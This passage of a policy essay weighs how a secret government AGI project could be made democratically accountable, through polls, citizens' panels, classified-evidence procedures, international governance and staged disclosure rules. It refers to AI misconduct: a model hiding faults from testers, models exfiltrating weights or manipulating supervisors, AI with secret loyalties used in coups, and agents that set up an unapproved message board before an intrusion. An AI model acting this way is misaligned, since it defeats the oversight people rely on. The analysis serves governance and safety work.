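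Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can be fairly confident that differences in the answers came from the secrecy, the outcome or the explanation. The experiments are less informative about how strong these effects would be in a real dispute, where journalists and opposing politicians argue about the facts, and none of them concerned AI. They measured whether people accepted a decision, which is legitimacy in Weber's sense, but if openness makes people less willing to accept a bad decision, that is a reason for openness.

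### Is a stable majority a mandate?

Some poll sponsors interpret the results as instructions. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the public's preferences "a clear mandate", and Fathom also uses the word "mandate".

The wording of a poll question affects the size of the majority for AI oversight but seldom reverses it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about oversight in eight ways and found support between 59 and 78 percent. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most of its safety questions. Hearing opposing arguments doesn't seem to change many minds either. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults and found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, yet bipartisan majorities still backed five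 proposals to regulate AI.

Political scientists have defended relying on such majorities. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that collective opinion is mostly stable and sensible even though individuals know little, because their random errors cancel out. Sidney Verba pointed out that a good survey gives everyone an equal chance of being heard, including poor people who rarely vote or lobby. By that measure, a poll can represent the country better than a congressional hearing.

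This argument is quite strong for safety rules. If officials ran an AGI project without independent testing or a reliable way to shut the system down, they could not plausibly claim to be doing what the public wanted. The argument is much weaker for the project itself, because no similar majority has asked for one. People's errors also don't cancel out when they come from the same source, and officials would control most of what people knew about a classified project.

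Even if polls showed a large and steady majority for a government AGI project, that would not authorize it. Survey respondents can't add conditions or withdraw their approval when the facts change, and nobody has to follow their answers. Pollsters also can't ask about a project whose existence is secret without revealing it, so a poll could at most measure support for a hypothetical version. Congress could act on the same opinion by passing a law that authorized the project and stated its purpose and limits, and a later Congress could repeal that law.

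The elections of November 2026 came closer to a binding public decision on AI, but they didn't settle who should control it. Just before the vote, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Data centers were a prominent issue in several major races. But the Associated Press and NORC had found in October that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of public support for or opposition to a government project.

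## Citizens' assemblies on AI and on classified matters

In a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot spends days learning about an issue and discussing it before making recommendations. Governments have held hundreds of these assemblies. Supporters think they show what the public would want if it had time to study a question, whereas people answer most poll questions in seconds. A mini-public on a secret AGI project would be difficult because officials would withhold some of what the members needed to learn.

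### How a mini-public works

Organizers of citizens' assemblies usually start by inviting thousands of people at random. They then draw a smaller group from those who accept, matching it to the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. They need this second draw because few people accept, and those who do tend to be better educated and more interested in politics. Many organizers also pay the members, which helps people on low wages attend. Even so, people who ignored the invitation may have different views from those who accepted it.

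The members then hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with one another. A committee with people from several sides often checks the briefing material, since whoever writes it can steer the result. Facilitators run small-group discussions and try to stop a few confident people from dominating. The members then vote on recommendations, which often need a large majority to pass. They give the approved recommendations to the officials who called the assembly, who can usually ignore them.

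The term "mini-public" goes back to Robert Dahl, the critic of nuclear guardianship. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen people who would study one issue for about a year, with advice from specialists. They could hold hearings and commission research. Dahl wanted the minipopulus to assist legislators, without replacing them, on questions that experts had come to dominate. Peter Dienel in Germany and Ned Crosby in the United States had already tried out small citizen juries on public policy in the 1970s.

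Dahl thought such a group's judgment could stand for the whole public's, because everyone else would probably reach a similar judgment if they could learn as much. This is a kind of hypothetical consent, but it is harder to abuse than an official's claim that reasonable citizens would agree, because real people have to hear the reasons and may reject them.

### Three exercises on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to Agence Europe (2024), the organizers sent 16,000 invitations, selected 60 people at random, and held the first meeting on the weekend of February 24. The panel met for three weekends and agreed on nine messages. One, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help people at work without replacing them.

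Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, written by a company that helped run the panel, explains that the members produced a vision of what is desirable in AI instead of a list of recommendations. That made it hard to tell whether anyone followed their advice. The timing was also poor, because they presented their conclusions on May 25, four days after EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Press Club Brussels notes that the members were worried about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, and that EU policy did not cover these subjects well enough.

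Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how the county government should use AI. They spent three weekends considering bias, accuracy, the environmental impact of data centers, and ways AI might make county services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a November 2026 public discussion. The county can act on many of the approved proposals itself because they concern its own offices.

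Engaged California, a state program, reaches many more people but uses a looser method. It began in 2025 with survivors of the Los Angeles fires, who compared 19 policy options and chose priorities for rebuilding. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), written by supporters of the program, said the results were already influencing decisions on burying power lines and on fire-resistant building standards. In July 2025 the state asked its own employees how to make government more efficient. On May 7, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened a third subject, AI's effect on jobs and the economy, to all residents, starting with a ten-minute online survey. Respondents could then volunteer for live discussions, which the organizers intended to hold with a random and representative group.

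On May 21 Newsom ordered state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable" (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, *California wants to hear from you*, 2026). His office announced the results in October. The most popular themes were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use (Newsroom America, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026). The announcement did not give the number of participants or separate the volunteers' views from those of people chosen at random. Without those figures, nobody can tell how well the themes represent Californians' views.

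A law that Newsom signed on September 19 makes the program permanent from January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026) lets the leader of either legislative chamber, or a member of the governor's cabinet, choose the topics. Outside organizations that give money may not help choose a topic or join the deliberation. Each year the state must report whether it carried out earlier recommendations. But the law requires only a "diverse group" of participants, not selection by lot. The program runs only when the legislature or a state agency pays for it, or during a declared emergency.

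Californians had little to do with the state proposal most relevant to an AGI project, a plan Newsom released in November that would let state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. Four experts wrote the plan, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state had asked residents about jobs and experts about losing control of AI, roughly the division of labor that Dahl objected to. None of the three exercises addressed Lazar and Pascal's question of whether a democracy should let anyone pursue AGI.

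### Deliberating without the secrets

A security research center at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, convened a citizens' panel on how national security agencies process personal data. The members discussed unclassified scenarios and saw no secret information. The researchers also commissioned a survey, for which the polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults in late 2024 and another 519 people aged 18 to 24, according to Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025).

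The Alan Turing Institute's *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* reports that people did not think a machine reading their data was inherently less intrusive than a person reading it. This finding is useful to officials, who might have assumed otherwise. People cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy. They gave high priority to strong oversight in every setting but knew very little about the oversight that already existed.

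People can evidently say what they want from a secret agency without reading its files. But a scenario contains only the facts its author put in. The members could say that accuracy mattered, but they couldn't find out whether the agencies' actual systems were accurate. The researchers expect that telling the public more about existing oversight would significantly increase trust. That may be right, but people who trust an overseer because they have heard of it still don't know whether it does its job.

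### Jurors and classified evidence

American courts sometimes show secrets to citizens who have no security clearance. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs criminal cases that involve classified information, such as the trial of an accused spy. Before the act, defendants could threaten to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic called "graymail". According to the Congressional Research Service, the act lets a judge decide which secrets are admissible before anyone mentions them in open court.

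The procedure has several steps:

1. The defendant tells the court and the prosecutors before trial which classified information he expects to disclose.
2. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed, on whether that information is relevant and admissible.
3. The government may offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the secret would prove. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself.
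4. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, or imposes a smaller penalty such as striking out part of the prosecution's case.

Jurors don't need clearances to handle classified material, though court staff and defense lawyers generally do. The Congressional Research Service report *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* explains that the security procedures don't require anyone to investigate or clear jurors, and may not interfere with the jury's work. Jurors can therefore read a classified document if the judge admits it as evidence. After the verdict, the government may ask the judge to warn them not to reveal what they read. The act's definition of classified information, in the U.S. Code (2021), includes Restricted Data, so a jury could in principle see nuclear secrets. A clearance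 requirement would let the executive branch, which brings the prosecution, influence who sits on the jury.

Juries are a limited precedent for citizens' assemblies on classified matters. Jurors see only the evidence the judge allows, often as a summary, and they decide whether one person broke the law, not whether the secret program was a good idea. The executive can also keep a secret from them by giving up the case. In 1989 a judge dismissed charges against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief involved in the Iran-Contra affair, after the attorney general refused to let him use classified information in his defense.

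In that case, though, the government lost its prosecution because it withheld the information. Officials who withhold facts from the Gang of Eight usually face no consequences. Congress could attach a consequence to withholding information from a citizens' panel on AGI by requiring a training run to stay paused if officials refuse to give the panel what a judge thinks it needs.

### Whether to resume a paused training run

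Suppose engineers in a government AGI project have stopped training a model because it hid its actions from its testers. The engineers believe they have fixed the fault. The managers want to resume and say a rival state is six months behind. Publishing a full account of the fault would help an attacker, and publishing the intelligence about the rival would expose its source. Citizens chosen by lot could take part in the decision in at least three ways.

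**Deliberating only on the rules.** A panel of perhaps 150 people could meet in public before any such pause, without seeing anything secret. It would recommend who must approve a resumption, what evidence they need, and how soon the public must hear that training has stopped. Congress could then put the recommendations into law. This is second-order publicity with citizens taking part, and the British study suggests that they could do it well. The panel would cause no delay during the pause, because officials would only have to follow the rules.

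The panel couldn't check that the managers followed the rules. If the rules covered "serious" faults, the managers could call this one minor. The members might also not have foreseen the fault that occurred. Pozen describes the same difficulty with broad accounts of a secret program. This design would work much better if an outside inspector could see each pause and announce whether the rules applied.

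Twelve citizens could swear secrecy, read the test results and the intelligence, and vote. They would judge the actual evidence and have no careers in the project to protect. They could probably finish within a week or two.

A group that small may not resemble the public, however. If one person in ten belongs to some minority, a random panel of 12 has a 28 percent chance of including nobody from it, compared with about 0.2 percent for a panel of 60. If 60 percent of the public wanted to keep the run paused, a random panel of 12 would have a majority for that view only about two times in three, compared with roughly 99 times in 100 for a panel of 150. Discussion might change members' minds, but with so few people the result would still depend heavily on who was selected.

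A trial also has a defense lawyer to challenge the prosecution's evidence, while the sworn panel might hear only from managers who wanted to resume. Congress could give the panel a security-cleared advocate to argue against resuming. But nothing would let the panel explain its decision to voters, who would learn at most that 12 strangers had said yes. Foreign intelligence services would have a strong reason to identify the panel's members, and background checks would let the executive reject members.

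**Pairing a public panel with cleared experts.** The panel would again be large and meet mostly in public, but it could question experts with full access to the project. It might ask whether the fault had reappeared since the repair, how likely the experts thought another failure was, and how many of them would wait. The experts would answer without giving technical details. The panel would then weigh the risk against the value of staying ahead. This is the moral part of the decision, on which Dahl thought experts had no special claim.

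The panel would depend heavily on the experts who answer its questions. If the project's director chose them, their answers would be little more credible than a press release. Legislators from each party could appoint some of the experts, who could be required to report their disagreements. Officials would also want to censor some answers. A judge could review those decisions using a test like the one in the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), asking whether the panel could decide substantially as well with a substitute for the censored answer. Some answers would still be misleading. For example, "the fault has not reappeared" may be true because the repair worked or because the model has learned to hide the fault better, and the panel would need to know enough to ask which.

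Time is the other problem. Belgium's panel presented its conclusions three months after its first meeting, and Aschenbrenner's example of a useful pause also lasted three months. If a government began recruiting only after the fault appeared, the pause would end before the panel reached its conclusions. The government would need a standing panel, with members already trained and some replaced each year.

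For a pause of more than a few weeks, a standing public panel with cleared experts looks like the best of the three designs, provided that a public panel has already helped write the rules. If the managers were right that the rival was close, keeping the run paused until the panel answered would have a real downside. But if they could skip the panel by claiming urgency, they would probably treat most decisions as urgent.

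### Lafont's objection and Landemore's defense

Critics have accused citizens' assemblies of taking power from elected representatives. Maarten Demarsin, an organizer of the Belgian panel, told Democracy Technologies that its aim was not to replace legislators. That answers the criticism for a panel that only gives advice. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) about the citizens who were not selected.

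Lafont points out that a randomly selected mini-public resembles the wider public when it first meets, but learning and discussion are supposed to change its members' minds. By the end, they may disagree with the people they resembled. If the government then adopts their conclusions, everyone else must obey a decision that they didn't take part in and may not accept, which she calls blind deference. Voters also can't vote the members out. She would use mini-publics to start public arguments, for example by showing that people who study a policy turn against it, and delay the decision until the wider public has been persuaded.

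Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that elections favor people who are wealthy, well connected or unusually confident, whereas a lottery gives everybody the same chance of holding power. Most citizens would have to defer to such an assembly, but they already defer to elected legislators when they obey laws whose debates they never followed. Her proposed assembly would have at least 150 members, take proposals from the public online, and be able to send important questions to a referendum. In a similar process in Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

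Landemore argues well that deference to a public assembly need not be blind, because outsiders can read its evidence, follow its reasoning and campaign against its conclusions. That argument doesn't cover the 12 sworn citizens, who would deliberate in private, and her own theory counts transparency among the basic principles of an open democracy. People accept verdicts from juries, which also deliberate in private, but spectators and reporters have usually heard most of the evidence by then. A jury also decides the fate of one defendant, while the panel would be accepting a risk for the whole country.

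The design with cleared experts falls in between. Outsiders could read the questions and answers and object that the panel had missed something, but they would have to trust the experts as much as the panel's members did. Lafont's objection is weakest against a panel on the rules, because the public could hear everything the panel heard, and could do so before Congress voted. The same is true of a panel on whether the United States should build AGI at all. The country has no national referendum, so the panel's recommendation would have to go to Congress, and voters could punish members of Congress who ignored it.

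## How an AGI project differs from the earlier cases

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons, who writes on nuclear policy, argues that nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AGI in some important respects. A president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can more or less alone decide to release a dangerous model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can start to remove him under the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives answer mainly to investors. Governments also guard their nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models.

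A government AGI project would remove some of the differences between bombs and commercial AI, since an elected president would be in charge and soldiers could guard the model weights. However, Congress can't impeach a president over a decision it hasn't heard about, and officers can't refuse an order given to an AI system instead of to them.

A former nuclear war planner defends the comparison with nuclear weapons in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026). He would require a named person to be accountable for the most dangerous AI systems, records that auditors can check, a second person's agreement before any irreversible step, and a legal power to shut a system down. None of these rules depends on AI being much like a bomb. The historian Adam Tooze is more suspicious of analogies, and warns in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that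 people choose comforting ones, such as a nuclear arms race that ended well. The earlier cases of secrecy also come from democracies that survived them, so they may understate what could go wrong.

### Civilian uses everywhere

Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian report on an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, points out that nuclear technology has fairly well-defined uses, while AI is useful in almost every sector. When Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to make weapons, it could expect to get them. An AGI system that Congress paid for as a defense project could also design drugs, examine tax returns and do most office jobs. Officials who hid what it could do would be hiding facts that people need when they choose a career or vote on schools.

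It would also be hard to say when the project had succeeded. The first atomic test took place on a known date, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* notes that owning even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. AI's strategic value, by contrast, grows gradually. If a law took effect only when the project "achieved AGI", managers could keep arguing that they hadn't.

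Atomic energy, like AI, had civilian uses, and a single congressional committee oversaw both bombs and reactors. Wide use of AI may help voters, because millions of people use it and can form some idea of what a better version would do, whereas almost no one outside the Manhattan Project had any experience of an atomic bomb before the attack on Hiroshima. But their experience would be a poor guide if the government's system were far ahead of the public ones.

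### Weeks instead of years

Truman took about four months to decide on the hydrogen bomb, and the first test came 33 months later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks AGI may leave much less time. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he argues that if AI moves quickly from human ability to far beyond it, officials won't be able to draft and review regulations fast enough. He compares the problem to a military campaign, which generals can't run by issuing regulations. The faster events move, the more the result depends on the character and competence of the few people in charge.

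The central banks are an encouraging precedent because they show that a legislature can take its time deciding which powers officials may use quickly. In 2008 the Fed lent enormous sums within days under a law from 1932. The project's leaders would also have some control over the pace, since they could stop training while they investigated a problem. For fast warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse wants an emergency channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Making sure that someone outside the executive branch got the message, understood it and could act on it would be harder than sending it quickly.

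### Choices that nobody can take back

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of an AI more powerful than people would be irreversible, and that it could happen before anyone released the system. During training, a model might copy its weights to outside computers or manipulate its supervisors. Political control could also become permanent. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

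Congress still had the power to end the bulk collection of phone records and to restrict the CIA's interrogators, and it did both. It might not have that kind of power over leaders who already controlled AGI.

Earlier decisions were also irreversible for the people they killed, and the more extreme predictions about AGI may be wrong. Forethought lists the possibility that not much happens, because progress slows and competitors catch up. Refusing to build AGI could also be irreversible if a hostile state built it first. Still, officials would need approval from someone outside the project before taking steps that nobody can undo, and a promise to publish the facts later would not be enough.

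### Fewer people who could object

Some of the Manhattan Project's many workers objected or passed on its secrets, and Ellsberg and Snowden could leak files because their employers needed staff who could read them. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented a worse outcome. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials and soldiers, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly.

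If AI systems did most of the research, an AGI project might need only a few carefully vetted people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how senior officials could gain exclusive access to AI that surpassed people at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to seize power. It recommends that auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, where hidden training makes a system serve one person.

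AI systems may be easier to audit than people because they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. Forethought wants the government to log its use of AI and automatically report suspicious behavior to a court or a congressional committee. Unlike a leak, such a report would be legal and wouldn't require courage. But Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, caution that researchers still don't know how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they set up an unapproved message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to War on the Rocks. Those records helped investigators afterward but didn't prevent the attack.

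Developers could also train the project's AI to refuse illegal orders. It might do this more reliably than a frightened soldier, but someone has to decide which orders count as illegal. If that person worked in secret, citizens would face the same problem they did with the Justice Department's secret opinions on interrogation.

### A stronger state or a weaker one

Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people stay free only while the state and society are roughly matched in power. AGI could upset that balance in either direction. A state with AGI could analyze every camera feed and punish every small offense, becoming what they call a "despotic Leviathan". They give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs and did so until regulators ordered a recall in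 2022. Police often ignore it when people do this. If machines watched every driver, the same law would become much harsher without legislators voting to change it.

The opposite danger is an "absent Leviathan". If companies, criminals and private groups got AGI before the government could use it well, the state might lose public respect and the ability to enforce laws or protect elections. This is a good reason for the government to have some AI capacity, and perhaps its own project. But the despotic danger is a reason not to let that project operate in secret, because citizens couldn't resist surveillance they didn't know about. Congress could require separate, public permission before anyone used the system to monitor Americans.

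Bullock and colleagues also expect benefits, including fairer tax enforcement and new ways to consult millions of citizens. But they point out that nobody can punish an AI as they would an official, and that one widely used model could repeat a harmful decision across many agencies. To keep officials accountable, they recommend keeping people in charge of important decisions and developing better tools for explaining what an AI did and for protecting privacy.

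### Do people abroad deserve a say?

If a national AGI project risked a global catastrophe, people in other countries would share that risk but have no vote on it. The usual argument for including them is the all-affected principle. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl said roughly that everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government.

The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and that the outcome depends on who decides. He concluded that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected must cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, so nearly everybody in the world would get a vote on nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a different objection in 1974. If several men want to marry the same woman, her choice affects them all,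 but none of them deserves a vote on it. His example is persuasive because the choice belongs to her, and it is much less clear that Americans have the same right to choose a risk for Kenyans.

Some theorists prefer a narrower rule under which a government owes a vote only to the people it commands. Foreigners would then have no vote on an ordinary American program, but they would have a claim if the project became a de facto world government. A defender of national control could also argue that giving a dictatorship a vote would empower its rulers, not its citizens. Even without a vote, people abroad might deserve to be warned of a danger. During the Second World War, Britain got a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but it was an ally with its own atomic research to trade.

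Bostrom would include foreigners by leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom calculates that an American government project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. On a scale where 1 means that one person holds everything, he puts inequality under such a project at about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide.

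That is a small improvement, and it depends on money. The richest 1 percent own almost half the world's wealth. In Bostrom's example, the founders could get shares that carry 1,000 votes each, while the shares anyone can buy carry one. But he argues that poor people would have even less influence under the realistic alternatives, and that charities or governments could buy shares for them. Shareholders might also learn more than voters would about a classified project, because companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their main risks. But Bostrom counts these disclosure rules among the reasons AI companies have stayed private, and suggests that regulators might waive some rules or a company might list its shares abroad.

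Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project run by several governments, modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built a satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or choosing the values the AI should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

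The project would also give the founders some physical control. It would encrypt the weights and split them among the founding countries, and two-thirds of those countries would have to agree to unlock them. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Countries that stopped training advanced models themselves would get cheap access to the AI, a share in the project and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

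Forethought admits that its list of founding countries is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and that involving more governments could make secrets harder to protect. Splitting the weights might make a complete copy harder to steal, but spies could look for the kill switches in nine or so countries. The plan's main democratic advantage, which Forethought doesn't emphasize, is that governments would probably need a public treaty to create the project. The Senate and other legislatures could then debate the treaty, which they could not do with the secret Quebec Agreement.

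Neither plan would help Americans much if officials also hid the project's decisions from them. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Forethought expects that officials would design a government AI project during a crisis, relying on whatever plan already existed, so it wants someone to write a careful one now. Its suggestions include outside audits, oversight that works with classified information, and sunset clauses, which end a legal power unless the legislature renews it. Senate confirmation, which Aschenbrenner suggests, and fixed disclosure dates like the Fed's would also fit such a plan.

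Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's technical teams report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set amount or a model shows a listed ability. As of 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time that power doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. The abilities that trigger a report should be well short of those that would require a pause, so that leaders have time to respond. Her reports would go to the board, selected executive officials, the internal auditors and a risk team, so Congress would have to add itself and the public as recipients to make the project accountable to voters.

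| Safeguard | How it would help | Security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public statute with a stated purpose, permitted uses and an end date | Voters know what Congress approved and can oppose its renewal | Rivals learn that the project exists and may race or try sabotage |
| Senate-confirmed heads | Senators can reject a nominee, and voters know who is responsible | Foreign spies know whom to target, and a vacancy could delay decisions |
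| Cleared overseers with their own technical staff | Congress can check what managers tell it | More people could leak secrets or become spies |
| Published capability thresholds | Managers can't decide afterward which abilities matter | Rivals learn which abilities the project expects and tests for |
| Fixed disclosure dates | Officials can't delay embarrassing news indefinitely | Rivals can track progress, and an unrepaired fault could help an attacker |
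| Logs of what the AI does | Auditors can find misuse that no employee reports | A thief who stole the logs could learn the project's methods |

None of these safeguards requires publishing the weights, but together they would slow the project somewhat and give foreign intelligence services more information to use. Forethought makes a similar concession about rules for government AI, writing that protecting democracy matters only if it survives foreign competition.

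### When the system can do AI research

Suppose Congress has created an AGI project with all of these safeguards. One published threshold is reached when a system can complete, without help, AI research projects that would take a skilled person a month. On Day 1 a test shows that the newest model can do this. The managers want to run 100,000 copies of it to design its successor.

Under the statute, crossing the threshold automatically caps the number of copies doing research. The project's safety board can lift the cap for 60 days, and after that only a new law can keep it lifted.

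| When | Who learns | What they learn | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Director, safety board and president | Full test results | The director or president could shut the system down, and the board could keep the cap |
| Day 3 | Cleared members of Congress, their technical staff and auditors | The same results, plus the system's logs | Nothing immediately, but they could question the managers and prepare to oppose a renewal |
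| Day 8 | The public | Which threshold the system crossed, when, and that the cap applies | Nothing directly, but voters could lobby Congress |
| Day 15 | Everyone | That the board has voted to lift the cap, and by what margin | Members of Congress could start a public debate |
| Day 75 | Everyone | Whether Congress has renewed the permission | Congress could restore the cap by doing nothing |
| Day 180 | The public | The board's reasons and dissents, and a summary of any accidents | Voters could punish those responsible at the next election |

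The end date matters most because the other checks have weaknesses. Under the Slaughter ruling, the president could probably fire board members who kept the cap. The president could also veto a law to restore it. With a 60-day limit, the president would need a new law to continue, so Congress could stop the president by not passing one.

Even 60 days might be too long. If the 100,000 copies made research five times faster, the project would make about ten months of ordinary progress before the permission ran out, and the model that Congress was debating would be out of date. The statute should therefore apply the cap as soon as the test result arrives, not when the overseers hear about it. Congress might also allow a smaller increase, such as 1,000 copies, until it votes.

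The managers could still avoid the threshold by designing a test that the model would fail, or by giving it a little unnecessary help so that its work didn't count. To guard against this, the overseers' own technical staff would need to choose and run some of the tests. An engineer who suspected cheating could use the dissent channel that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, in which a representative presents the complaint so that the engineer can stay anonymous. She wants the channel to resolve complaints, not just record them. In a project with very few engineers, though, managers might easily guess who had complained.

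The announcement on Day 8 would probably damage security the most. A rival would learn that the United States might soon move much faster, and the rival might steal, sabotage or attack while it still could. The week's delay would give the project some time to strengthen its defenses. If Kokotajlo is right about spies, the rival would soon find out anyway, though perhaps with less certainty. Congress could reduce the risk by announcing only that the system had crossed one of several thresholds, but voters would then know less about what the board had allowed.
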